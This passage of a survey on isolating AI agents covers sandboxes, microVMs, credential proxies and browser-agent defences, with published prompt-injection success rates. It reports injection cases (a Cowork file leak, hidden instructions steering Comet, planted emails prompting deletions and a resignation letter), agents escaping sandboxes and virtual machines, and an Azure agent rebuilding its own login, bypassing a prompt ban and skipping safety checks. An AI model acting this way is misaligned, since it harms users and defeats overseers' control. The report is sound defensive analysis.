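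Anthropic's principle is to "match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight." This is a good reason to give office workers a stronger boundary, but a weaker reason to give developers a lighter one. Claude Code's users approved 93% of requests, and although most of them had the skill to judge what they were approving, skill doesn't help much when people stop reading the requests.

Cowork's first version ran the whole agent, including the harness, inside a virtual machine. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox controls which commands must run inside it, and a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can lead to a command being exempted. Cowork had no such program, so no command could be exempted. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find out why.

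Anthropic later moved the harness out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer, leaving only code execution inside. It says this had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and networks the code can reach. But the harness processes untrusted text, so a flaw in the harness could now do more damage than before.

In all three products, the established components held up and the failures were in Anthropic's own additions. The Cowork file leak, for example, went through a network filter that Anthropic had written. Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of custom components, since hypervisors and system-call filters have already survived years of attacks.

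### Isolation and company security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their computers. It monitors which programs start, which files they open and where they connect, and alerts the security team to anything suspicious. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software couldn't detect what the agent was doing. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, which appears to the software as a single process, so the software cannot inspect the files and programs inside it.

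As a workaround, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring, which some companies need for compliance. Other products that run agents in virtual machines on employees' computers presumably have the same problem. Process sandboxes avoid it because sandboxed commands still run as ordinary processes on the host.

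### Codex on each operating system

Codex also uses a process sandbox on the user's machine, but unlike Claude Code's, it is on by default. According to OpenAI, the mechanism depends on the operating system. On macOS, Codex runs each command under a Seatbelt profile that matches the mode the user has chosen. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap and seccomp. Windows users can run Codex inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, where it uses the Linux sandbox, or natively with a separate Windows sandbox. Anthropic lists native Windows support for its own sandbox as planned.

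The default limits on writing and network access are similar on all of them. Codex recommends starting in read-only mode in a folder without version control, where mistakes are harder to reverse.

Some parts of the project folder stay read-only even in the normal mode, including Codex's own settings and the `.git` folder, where Git stores its version-control data. OpenAI probably protects `.git` because Git runs certain files there as programs, so sandboxed code could add one that later runs with full privileges. The drawback is that even an ordinary commit has to run outside the sandbox, because it writes to `.git`.

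A sandbox may not work inside a Docker container, because the container's own restrictions may block operations that bubblewrap needs. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and turning off the Codex sandbox inside it. A malicious project can then take anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, so OpenAI recommends this only for trusted code. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for the same situation, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about it.

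### Running sandboxes by the million

The Chinese technology company Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding models, the largest published test of agent sandboxes. In this kind of training, the model tries to fix a bug in a real project, the sandbox runs the project's tests, and the result determines the model's reward. If a test fails because of the sandbox, a correct fix earns no reward.

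*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) explains that Tencent preferred gVisor to microVMs partly because of cost. According to the paper, microVMs have to run directly on physical servers, while gVisor also works inside ordinary virtual machines. To find out how often gVisor caused failures, the engineers ran 74,379 test cases both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor, compared with 86.78% in ordinary containers. After the engineers fixed the problems they found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%.

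gVisor imitates Linux, so it shouldn't be able to do better than Linux itself. Its lead of 0.13 percentage points is probably noise, since some of the tests pass or fail at random. The average also hides some remaining gaps. In one set of 7,046 cases, gVisor still trailed by 0.92 points. And because the engineers fixed bugs that these same cases had exposed, projects outside the set could fail a little more often. The original gap of 1.6 points may be a better guide to how gVisor handles unfamiliar code, though many of the fixes are now part of gVisor for everyone.

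Some of the failures were caused by bugs in gVisor, such as one that kept a processor core 96.6% busy whenever an agent used the terminal program tmux. Others came from missing features, including a system call for copying parts of files. A third group came from flaws in the projects. For example, one Android build sometimes tried to delete a folder while another part of the build was still writing to it. The build also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container, which showed that the sandbox wasn't the root cause, although gVisor's slower system calls made the clash more likely.

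Organisations that run many agents also need software to create sandboxes, keep track of them and shut them down. Many already use Kubernetes, which manages containers across large groups of machines but was designed mainly for web services. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents. An agent may work for a few minutes, sit idle for hours and then need the same files again. Kubernetes (2026) describes how Agent Sandbox shuts down an idle environment to save resources and later resumes it with the same state and network name.

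Agent Sandbox leaves isolation to gVisor or to Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine, according to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation. Starting a new environment takes about a second, which is long enough for a user to notice. Operators can avoid this delay by keeping a pool of environments ready and assigning one on request, but this leaves machines idle.

### How much isolation an agent needs

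Docker argues that coding agents need hardware isolation. Docker Sandboxes gives each session a microVM with a private copy of Docker inside, so an agent can build and run containers without privileges on the host. Firecracker doesn't run on macOS or Windows, so Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor, which uses the hypervisor built into each operating system. Docker claims that this design ends the trade-off between safety and speed, but it sells the product and gives the start-up time only as "seconds".

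Docker's point about convenience is more persuasive, because developers will skip a sandbox that is slow or awkward. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from Prasakis's own professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, so the figure is only a rough indication. Still, it suggests that running agents with no isolation may be the most common practice.

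shayon.dev takes the opposite view about agents on a developer's own machine. There, the usual danger is a mostly helpful agent that is careless or confused, and reads a password file or writes outside the project. Process limits prevent both, as long as the rules cover the file in question. A skilled attacker might get past them with a kernel bug, but shayon.dev doesn't regard that as the threat these limits are for. For servers that run code from many customers, the same article recommends gVisor or a microVM. Wang and Zheng also recommend microVMs for that purpose, even though their own sandbox is a lighter alternative.

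The disagreement is largely about whether to plan for a careless agent or a hostile one. Prasakis assumes a hostile agent, regardless of what made it hostile. The incidents in Anthropic's log fit a careless agent better, since none of them required a kernel bug. Some would have happened even with hardware isolation, because an agent with permission to delete branches on a remote server can do so from inside any sandbox.

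But carelessness and hostility are becoming harder to separate. The Claude models that escaped a sandbox were only trying to finish a task, and a model with strong hacking skills can look for kernel bugs on its own. A separate kernel does not guarantee that such models will stay contained. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that capable models have broken out of ordinary virtual machines.

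InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) concludes that operators should use virtual machines that expose as little as possible and should install fixes quickly. Sandbox products are often slow to install fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the projects behind gVisor, Firecracker and similar software usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public, but some products built on that software lagged by more than a year. The self-hosted version of E2B had gone 399 days without updating its default copy of Firecracker.

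For everyday work on trusted code, an always-on process sandbox probably prevents more harm than a microVM that people avoid using. The case for a separate, up-to-date kernel is much stronger when an agent runs strangers' code or the model is good at finding vulnerabilities. Either way, code that can read a secret and has unrestricted network access can send the secret out without escaping its isolation.

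## Controlling network access and keeping credentials out of reach

File and network restrictions depend on each other. If a sandbox restricts only files, hostile code can still send out whatever it can read, which always includes the project it is working on. Restricting only the network stops the code from sending anything itself, but the code can still change a file that the developer's shell will later run outside the sandbox, with full network access.

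Most agents need some network access. The one in the running example has to download a package and push a branch. Many runtimes therefore send outgoing traffic, or egress, through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays approved requests and refuses the rest. The proxy usually has an allowlist of destinations and sometimes a list of forbidden ones. The configuration OpenAI (2026) published for its own use of Codex allows the company's domains and Microsoft's login page, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can publish text. It also restricts web searches to OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so the agent's searches don't contact outside sites.

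### One request through the proxy

Once the agent has fixed the test, it runs `git push`. GitHub accepts a push only with an access token. If the developer puts the token in the sandbox, every program there can read it, including the setup script of the package the agent just installed. The developer can instead give the sandbox a placeholder and keep the real token with the proxy. OpenShell, an open-source agent runtime from NVIDIA, does this, and *Airlock* describes how.

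The sandbox can reach the network only through a channel to the proxy. When Git tries to connect to github.com, a small program in the sandbox intercepts the system call and passes the request along that channel. Address lookups use the same channel because they also send information out of the machine.

The proxy then checks the destination against its policy. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the policy can also depend on which program made the request, so it can let Git reach GitHub but block a test script. The proxy can't distinguish downloading code from pushing it by host name alone, because both go to github.com, and HTTPS encrypts the part of the request that differs. To allow reads and block writes on the same service, the proxy has to decrypt the request, which works only if programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate in place of GitHub's.

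If the request passes, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub, forwards the request and relays the reply. The placeholder is useless anywhere else. If an agent hit an authentication error and searched the machine for other tokens, as one did in Anthropic's incident log, it would find only placeholders.

The proxy also logs the destination and its decision. Codex can export such entries alongside the user's prompts and approval decisions. OpenAI uses them to work out why an agent did something that set off a security alert, and to see how often the network rules interrupt people's work.

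The real token can still reach the sandbox if a service repeats the request's headers in its reply, which *Airlock* warns can happen by accident. Whoever controls the agent can also use the token for anything the proxy approves, so a hijacked agent could push harmful code to the new branch without stealing the token.

### When the user delivers the attack

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt, in what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. When the employee ran the prompt, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often other attacks of this kind would succeed.

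Anthropic's model-based defences compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes. The instruction came from the user, so there was no mismatch for them to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

The proxy refuses connections to any outside address that isn't on the allowlist, regardless of who gave the instruction or why. Making the folder with the credentials unreadable would have stopped the attack one step earlier. Anthropic considers these network and file limits the only defence that works in such a case.

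Network restrictions work only if the user can't lift them. When a proxy prompts the user to approve an unfamiliar address, an attacker may already have persuaded that user to accept it. This is a good reason for companies to let administrators set the allowlist.

After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt in the company's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a canary string, a distinctive marker they could use to detect whether an agent had picked up the text.

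### What an allowed domain permits

The file leak in Cowork went through api.anthropic.com, which Cowork has to reach to use Claude. The malicious file contained the attacker's API key (a password for programs). Claude followed the file's hidden instructions and used this key to upload the user's other files through Anthropic's file-storage function. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was approved.

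Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" instead of a destination filter, because approving a domain approves every function available there. Allowing an agent to talk to Claude had also allowed it to upload files to any Anthropic account. Similarly, in the running example, an agent that can reach github.com to push a bug fix can also reach a stranger's repository, using a token the stranger supplies.

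Placeholders prevent an attacker from stealing the user's token, but the attacker in the Cowork case didn't need that token, so the proxy also has to refuse credentials that come from somewhere else.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that session. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent. The check has to run on the user's computer because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program that uses the service.

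Code that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy inside it. Only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms sit outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive such a takeover.

### OpenShell and Airlock

*How OpenShell Works* documents an earlier design in which the supervisor, which enforces policy, ran inside each sandbox. NVIDIA has since moved it outside the agent's workload, where the model's output can't influence it. In September 2026, after several laboratories reported agents breaking out of evaluation environments, NVIDIA (2026) launched a wider safety platform around OpenShell. It argues for independent controls on the grounds that the web became safe because browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages, not because web developers promised to behave.

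Users of OpenShell interact only with the gateway, which creates agents and receives their policies and credentials. The gateway starts a supervisor for each agent, which is the proxy that handled the push to GitHub. The broker, the program that intercepted Git's connection, starts the agent inside the sandbox and uses Landlock and seccomp to limit the agent's file access and network calls. Another component puts the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and closes every network path out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.

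Since one domain can offer many functions, a policy may permit more than its author realised. NVIDIA's policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within the operator's limits and, if it doesn't, returns a specific action that would exceed them. The prover covers only the permissions in its model, so it could miss a function that nobody thought to include. OpenShell is also adopting Cedar, an open policy language, partly because software can reliably compare Cedar policies, according to *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026).

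An agent and its supervisor running in separate containers on one machine share a kernel, so an agent that takes over the kernel also takes over the supervisor. *Airlock*, by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, moves the supervisor into its own virtual machine. It uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from one another and from the host. The agent's machine cannot use a network card or disk independently. Every connection and file access goes through the supervisor's machine, which also holds the credentials. An agent with complete control of its own machine would still have to get each request past the supervisor's policy.

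Airlock also protects the log, because agents in recent incidents disabled monitoring and altered records. The supervisor's machine copies its records to an outside append-only ledger. A new HTTPS connection has to wait for the ledger because it can't be undone, but file accesses don't wait.

To measure the slowdown, the researchers ran the agent OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, first with ordinary OpenShell in one virtual machine and then with Airlock's two. Airlock increased the average task time by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The ledger added another 3.6 seconds. Local work, which excludes the model and remote services, took a third longer, but most of the waiting was for the model. Large transfers slowed more, as throughput between the agent and the supervisor fell by 51–70%.

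These figures are rough. No commercial processor with the required Arm feature was available, so the researchers used a small development board that imitates it in software. The agent also took a different number of steps from run to run, which is probably why disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock.

The evaluation measures Airlock's speed. The argument for its security relies on an analysis of the design, which excludes misuse of services the policy permits. The Cowork upload was this kind of misuse, so a stronger boundary around the agent would not have prevented it without a more specific rule about what the agent could do at the approved address.

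### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft arrived at similar controls after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and can repair faults in customers' cloud systems. Microsoft describes four failures, none involving an attacker, that led it to redesign the agent's environment.

In an early test, an agent's GitHub token expired while the agent was preparing a code change. The agent could read the source code of its own harness, including the part that obtains tokens. It rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens to its disk. This was possible because the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote were all on one machine. Microsoft moved the model's code and tools into a separate microVM for each agent and kept the harness outside.

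On another occasion, the agent needed to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Its prompt prohibited this, but nothing on the network stopped it. The picture was only a test image, but it could have been customer data. The new design blocks the microVM's outgoing traffic unless a rule allows it.

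Tools in the microVM still have to log in to Azure, GitHub and other services. They request credentials as usual but receive a handle, a stricter version of OpenShell's placeholder. Each handle is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A handle for pushing to one repository doesn't work for another on the same site, and a copied handle stops working once the original request is complete. The proxy exchanges a valid handle for a short-lived credential as the request leaves. The agent therefore no longer has a standing credential, which would work at any time for anything its permissions allowed. Credentials are also renewed outside the microVM, so the agent doesn't have to rebuild them when a token expires.

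Handles don't cover secrets that a tool returns as ordinary data. The agent once found a credential in a customer's repository and repeated it in its investigation report. It also saved the credential to its memory, with a reminder not to use it. This left copies in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing the credential. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it, but the filter can remove only the secrets it recognises.

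In the remaining failure, the agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service became unavailable after the third check, and the agent went ahead anyway because the situation resembled one in its memory. Nothing leaked, and the agent had the authority to shut the machine down and used a valid route, so neither a proxy nor a handle would have helped. For now, Microsoft requires human approval for every change to production systems and blocks deletions.

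Microsoft also found that the agent could perform an action blocked in one tool through another channel. Microsoft has closed that gap but gives no figures on how often the agent failed before or after the redesign.

Microsoft's account of the redesign describes outgoing traffic as denied by default, but according to its *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*, the default mode for customers lets the agent reach any address on the internet. Administrators can instead choose an allowlist or route traffic through their company's network and firewall.

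Administrators can exempt package managers, code hosts and MCP servers from the firewall. Microsoft offers these exemptions, which it calls a transitional aid, because some firewalls filter by IP address, and services such as GitHub change their addresses often enough to break the agent. The exemptions are a significant concession because almost anyone can publish on GitHub and the public package registries.

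### Package mirrors and other shared services

A company can avoid giving a sandbox access to the public registries by running a package mirror, a server on its own network that downloads packages and passes them on. The sandbox's allowlist then needs only one internal address for packages. But the mirror has to reach the internet, so a flaw in it can give the sandbox internet access too. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation escaped through a service of this kind and then entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

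GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that if an agent can take over a destination on its allowlist, it can reach everything that destination can reach. This goes further than Anthropic's lesson from Cowork, which concerned functions a service offers on purpose. People usually write allowlists to stop data from leaving, so a mirror that only serves downloads looks harmless.

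GitLab recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the public internet. A package installer only needs to download files, so a package mirror should refuse its requests to change settings, renew tokens or use administrative functions. The mirror itself should connect only to the registries it serves, which limits what an attacker gains by taking it over. A mirror is also easier to monitor than most servers, because its normal traffic is short connections and small downloads, so a long-lived connection or a large outbound transfer stands out.

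Administrators can also reduce use of the mirror by installing packages in advance. Azure SRE Agent lets them add packages to the sandbox's disk image, so the agent doesn't have to download them while it works. This suits tasks that need a fixed set of tools better than coding tasks in which the agent chooses its own packages.

A proxy that holds credentials needs the same care as a mirror, because it processes requests from code that may be hostile, can reach the outside world, and has tokens worth stealing. OpenShell limits the damage from a compromise by giving each agent its own supervisor, although the gateway still manages credentials for all the agents.

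All of these limits work best when someone can list an agent's destinations in advance. That is realistic for an agent that fixes code, but much less so for one that browses the web.

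## Browsers operated by agents

A coding agent can do most of its work through a shell and a few known services, but booking a train or filing an expense claim usually means using a website, because most services have no interface for programs. MCP helps only if somebody has written a server for the service. With a browser, an agent can use almost any site its user can, and the site's owner doesn't have to build anything.

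This also makes the browser hard to secure, since many pages contain text written by strangers and the browser may hold the user's logins.

### How an agent reads and operates a page

At each step, the harness captures the page's state for the model, and the browser performs the action the model chooses, such as a click.

The most general way to capture a page is a screenshot. The model replies with an action and its coordinates, such as a click 640 pixels across and 412 down. This works on anything a person could see, including maps and charts. But the model can miss a small button, or click where a button was before an advert loaded and pushed it down the page.

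The harness can instead send the model the document object model (DOM), the tree of headings, links, buttons and other elements that the browser builds from the page's code. The model then names the element to act on, so it doesn't have to work out where on the screen to click. However, a large page can have thousands of elements, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the DOM doesn't show what is in a picture.

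A third option is the accessibility tree, which browsers derive from the DOM for screen readers. It lists each control by role and name, such as "button, Pay now". It is much shorter than the DOM but depends on the site's labels. If the developers used an icon for a button and forgot to label it, the model receives a button with no name.

Small error rates add up with any of these methods. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. It can go back if it opens the wrong page, but it often can't undo a payment it has submitted.

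The method also affects where an attacker can hide instructions. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes attacks that used URL text, tab titles and invisible form fields in the DOM. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers early that year for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. OpenAI's Atlas browser and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, read hidden elements on a page, while Chrome with Gemini, Perplexity's Comet and the other three did not. Screenshots are also vulnerable, because an attacker who knows the model's internals can alter an image's pixels to steer it.

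### Remote browsers and the user's own browser

A provider can run the agent's browser on its own servers. This remote browser typically opens without the user's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, so the agent starts logged out of every site. A planted instruction can still mislead the agent or make it leak what the user typed into the request, but it can't make the agent open the user's email. However, the user has to log in again wherever the task requires an account, and the agent then has access to that account for the rest of the session.

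An agent in the user's own browser can use any account the user is logged in to. In the running example, a logged-out agent can read the public issue thread but can't change the repository. In the developer's browser, the same agent could close issues, approve changes or edit the project's settings. GitHub can't easily distinguish the agent's clicks from the developer's, a problem that also comes up in Amazon's case against Perplexity. Replacing access tokens with placeholders doesn't help, because the browser automatically attaches the real cookies to each request.

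### Why the same-origin policy gives little protection

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to keep sites apart. It prevents a script from one origin from reading data that belongs to another, where an origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. A malicious page therefore can't read a bank page open in another tab, or even one that it embeds in a frame.

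The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop a person from copying a balance from their bank and pasting it into a forum. An agent can do the same thing by reading one site, keeping the text in its context and typing it into another site. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each site as a separate trust zone and the agent's conversation as another. Text from all the sites ends up together in that conversation, where the same-origin policy doesn't apply.

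According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed in 2025 that Comet could be controlled by instructions hidden in a web page, for example as white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it followed the instructions and acted on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. Fortune (2025) reports that Brave also warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

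Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft through an embedded frame on Atlas. The attacker's page embeds a page from another site and contains an instruction to include the embedded text in any summary and enter the summary in a form. When the user asks for a summary, the agent fills in the form, which submits itself to the attacker. This works only if the other site allows embedding and the browser sends that site's cookies. A malicious advert can also use this method to steal from the page that displays it.

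Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also read frames from other sites, so a successful injection could do the same there. Brave, Edge and Firefox did not read these frames, but their agents could do much less. Firefox, the most restrictive, gave its agent only the text of the outer page, and only when the user pressed a button. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection. Roesner told the University of Washington that these browsers were "a big step back for browser security".

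*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such injections succeed. In the test, the agent first does an ordinary task on a page with private data, such as an airline account, and then another task on a page on a second site, such as a Reddit thread, where an attacker has planted a request for that data. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for.

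In total, Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs and Comet in roughly 61–67%, depending on the model it used. The sites were imitations, and the researchers ran each pairing of sites only three times on these two browsers, so small differences mean little. The type of site mattered more. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker writes the whole form and the agent's job is to fill it in, but in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages.

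Some leaks happened without an attacker. When the researchers asked BrowserOS, an open-source agent browser, to summarise a page and write the summary on it, the agent always included private text from a second site embedded in a frame. It leaked nothing when it visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted text.

An attacker on one site can also use an agent to act on another site. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) finds that text planted in a page can lead browser agents to authorise access that the user did not mention in the task.

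Wang and colleagues propose a version of the same-origin policy for agents. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and keeps the label when the model rewrites the text. Before the agent writes labelled text on a different site, the browser requests the user's approval. This eliminated the leaks in their benchmark and slowed the agent by 2–6%. But agents often move data between sites for good reason, such as copying a flight time into a calendar, and each transfer would trigger another request. Users might soon approve these without reading them, as happened with Claude Code's permission requests.

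### Logged-out modes, blocked sites and confirmations

Withholding logins from the agent is the most reliable of the common defences against prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends using Atlas's logged-out mode for any task that doesn't need an account, and otherwise logging in only to the sites the task requires.

Vendors also block some sites. In its 2025 pilot, Claude for Chrome blocked sites offering financial services, adult content or pirated material, and users could grant or revoke access to individual sites. Blocking banks offers less protection if the agent can still open the user's email, because many services send password resets there.

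Most browser agents are supposed to ask before a purchase, a message or another step with serious consequences. This works only if the agent recognises that it has reached such a step. In one of Anthropic's tests, without the new safeguards, Claude read a malicious email with instructions to delete the user's emails for "mailbox hygiene" and a false assurance that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted them without asking. OpenAI describes a test in which a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent followed a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

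Supervised modes rely on the user watching. Chrome shows a log of the agent's steps, lets the user pause or take over at any time, and can leave the final step of a payment to the user. Watching every step removes much of the benefit of having an agent, so vendors are starting to automate the supervision. Anthropic's default for Claude in the browser's Cowork side panel is now "Automatically approve", in which an automated check allows lower-risk actions and blocks those that look unsafe. The check has access to the latest screenshot, which helps it assess what a click will do but also exposes it to anything an attacker has put on the page.

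### Chrome's action checker and site limits

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google design that treats the model planning the agent's actions as inherently vulnerable, because that model has to read untrusted pages.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt. The planning model reads the shop's page and proposes to click "Add to cart". Before Chrome performs the click, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The Critic receives information about the proposed action but never the unfiltered page, so an attacker's text on the page can't reach it directly. If the Critic rejects the action, it returns feedback and the planner tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

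This isolation limits what the Critic can judge. If a fake review steers the agent towards an overpriced T-shirt, adding it to the cart still fits the request, and the Critic would probably approve. The planner also produces the action that the Critic evaluates, so a hijacked planner might be able to disguise a harmful action as a useful one. Google Cloud promises that the Critic "vetoes the action instantly" when an attacker tries to hijack the agent through an injection, which is too strong a claim for a probabilistic control.

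The second part of the design, Agent Origin Sets, limits the sites the agent can use. A gating function, also isolated from page content, decides which origins are relevant to each task. The model can read content from some of them, but click and type only on a smaller set. Chrome withholds everything else, including frames from unrelated sites, so an instruction hidden in an unrelated advert never reaches the model. Even a hijacked agent could pass data only to the sites where it is allowed to type.

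Before the planner can visit a new origin, a variant of the Critic has to approve it. A web address can carry stolen data, so ordinary code restricts any address the model composes to known, public ones.

In effect, Chrome creates a new allowlist for each task, which suits an agent whose destinations nobody can list in advance. The list's quality depends on how well Chrome identifies relevant sites, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider it unclear how Chrome does this or how well the process withstands malicious input. Google began with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. That may be why Chrome still read frames from other sites when the two researchers tested it less than two months later.

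Origin limits don't help when the attacker's text and the user's data are on the same site. In the running example, the stranger's comment and the developer's repository are both on github.com. Likewise, a malicious email arrives in the same inbox as confidential ones.

Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly. For purchases and messages, the agent "will try to pause", so this protection depends partly on a model's judgement. While the planner is working, a classifier checks every page for planted instructions and can stop actions based on them.

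### Published attack rates

Google's engineers use an attack success rate from automated tests to judge changes to Chrome, but Parker doesn't give the figure. OpenAI's account of Atlas's defences doesn't include one either. Anthropic has published the most figures on its own browser agent. The rates for Atlas and Comet below come from Wang and colleagues.

The first reported attack tests of Claude for Chrome, from August 2025, covered 123 cases in 29 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them, in a mode where Claude took most actions without asking for confirmation. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

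In November 2025 Anthropic switched to an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against this attacker, the original safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4 only from 13.8% to 10.7%, a much smaller improvement than the first test had suggested. Newer safeguards lowered it to 2.0%, and to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic wrote that even 1% "represents meaningful risk".

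Later figures are lower still. *Section 8*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives one breach in 148 browser environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports none for Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios.

| Date | Agent or model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% without new safeguards, 11.2% with | Anthropic |
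| November 2025 | Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 148 environments | 1 environment breached | *Section 8* |
| 2026 | Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.8 | Known techniques combined | Under 0.08% with safeguards | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Comet, with three different models | Planted requests for private data, 150 runs per model | About 61–67% | Wang and colleagues |
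| June 2026 | Atlas with GPT-5.5 | Same test, 150 runs | 66% | Wang and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because some give the share of attempts that succeeded and others give the share of environments that an attacker breached at least once. These measures can differ widely. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without safeguards, where a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time and the rate of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

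The tests also differ in difficulty. In the Comet test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked private data in 92 of 150 runs, a far higher rate than any Anthropic reports for its extension. Anthropic's extra safeguards may explain part of the gap. The test's design may also contribute, because it gave the agent private data and then requested that data in text written to suit the page.

The closest thing to a comparison between vendors is a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, but not browser products. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September it reported 1.0% for its newer Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result from another company. These figures suggest that Claude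 models are harder to hijack, but they don't measure the defences Google has built into Chrome.

### Whether prompt injection in browsers can be solved

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It had used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack Atlas, rewarding it for attacks that worked. The attacking model could try a planted text on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the text before committing to it. It found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports, including the resignation letter. OpenAI then trained the agent against these attacks and released the improved version to all Atlas users. It expects to repeat this cycle for years, because attackers will keep adapting.

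Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks is the best evidence against OpenAI's view, but it is weaker than The Decoder's headline suggests. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a result of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random. In September Anthropic said it had created the attacks in its browser test against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer ones. Such a test can't show how a new model would fare against an attacker who studies it. Anthropic added that the old attacks still succeed against newer models without the additional safeguards.

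A model's measured resistance to attacks can also decline without any change to the model. In Gray Swan's coding test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.56% of the time in Anthropic's July report and 2.68% in its September report, both with extended thinking and without extra safeguards. At least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios in the July report and in 27 in the September report. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase, but the most likely reason is a stronger attacker.

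Outside researchers also continued to bypass AI browsers' guardrails in 2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX did so in June with several browsers, including Atlas and Comet.

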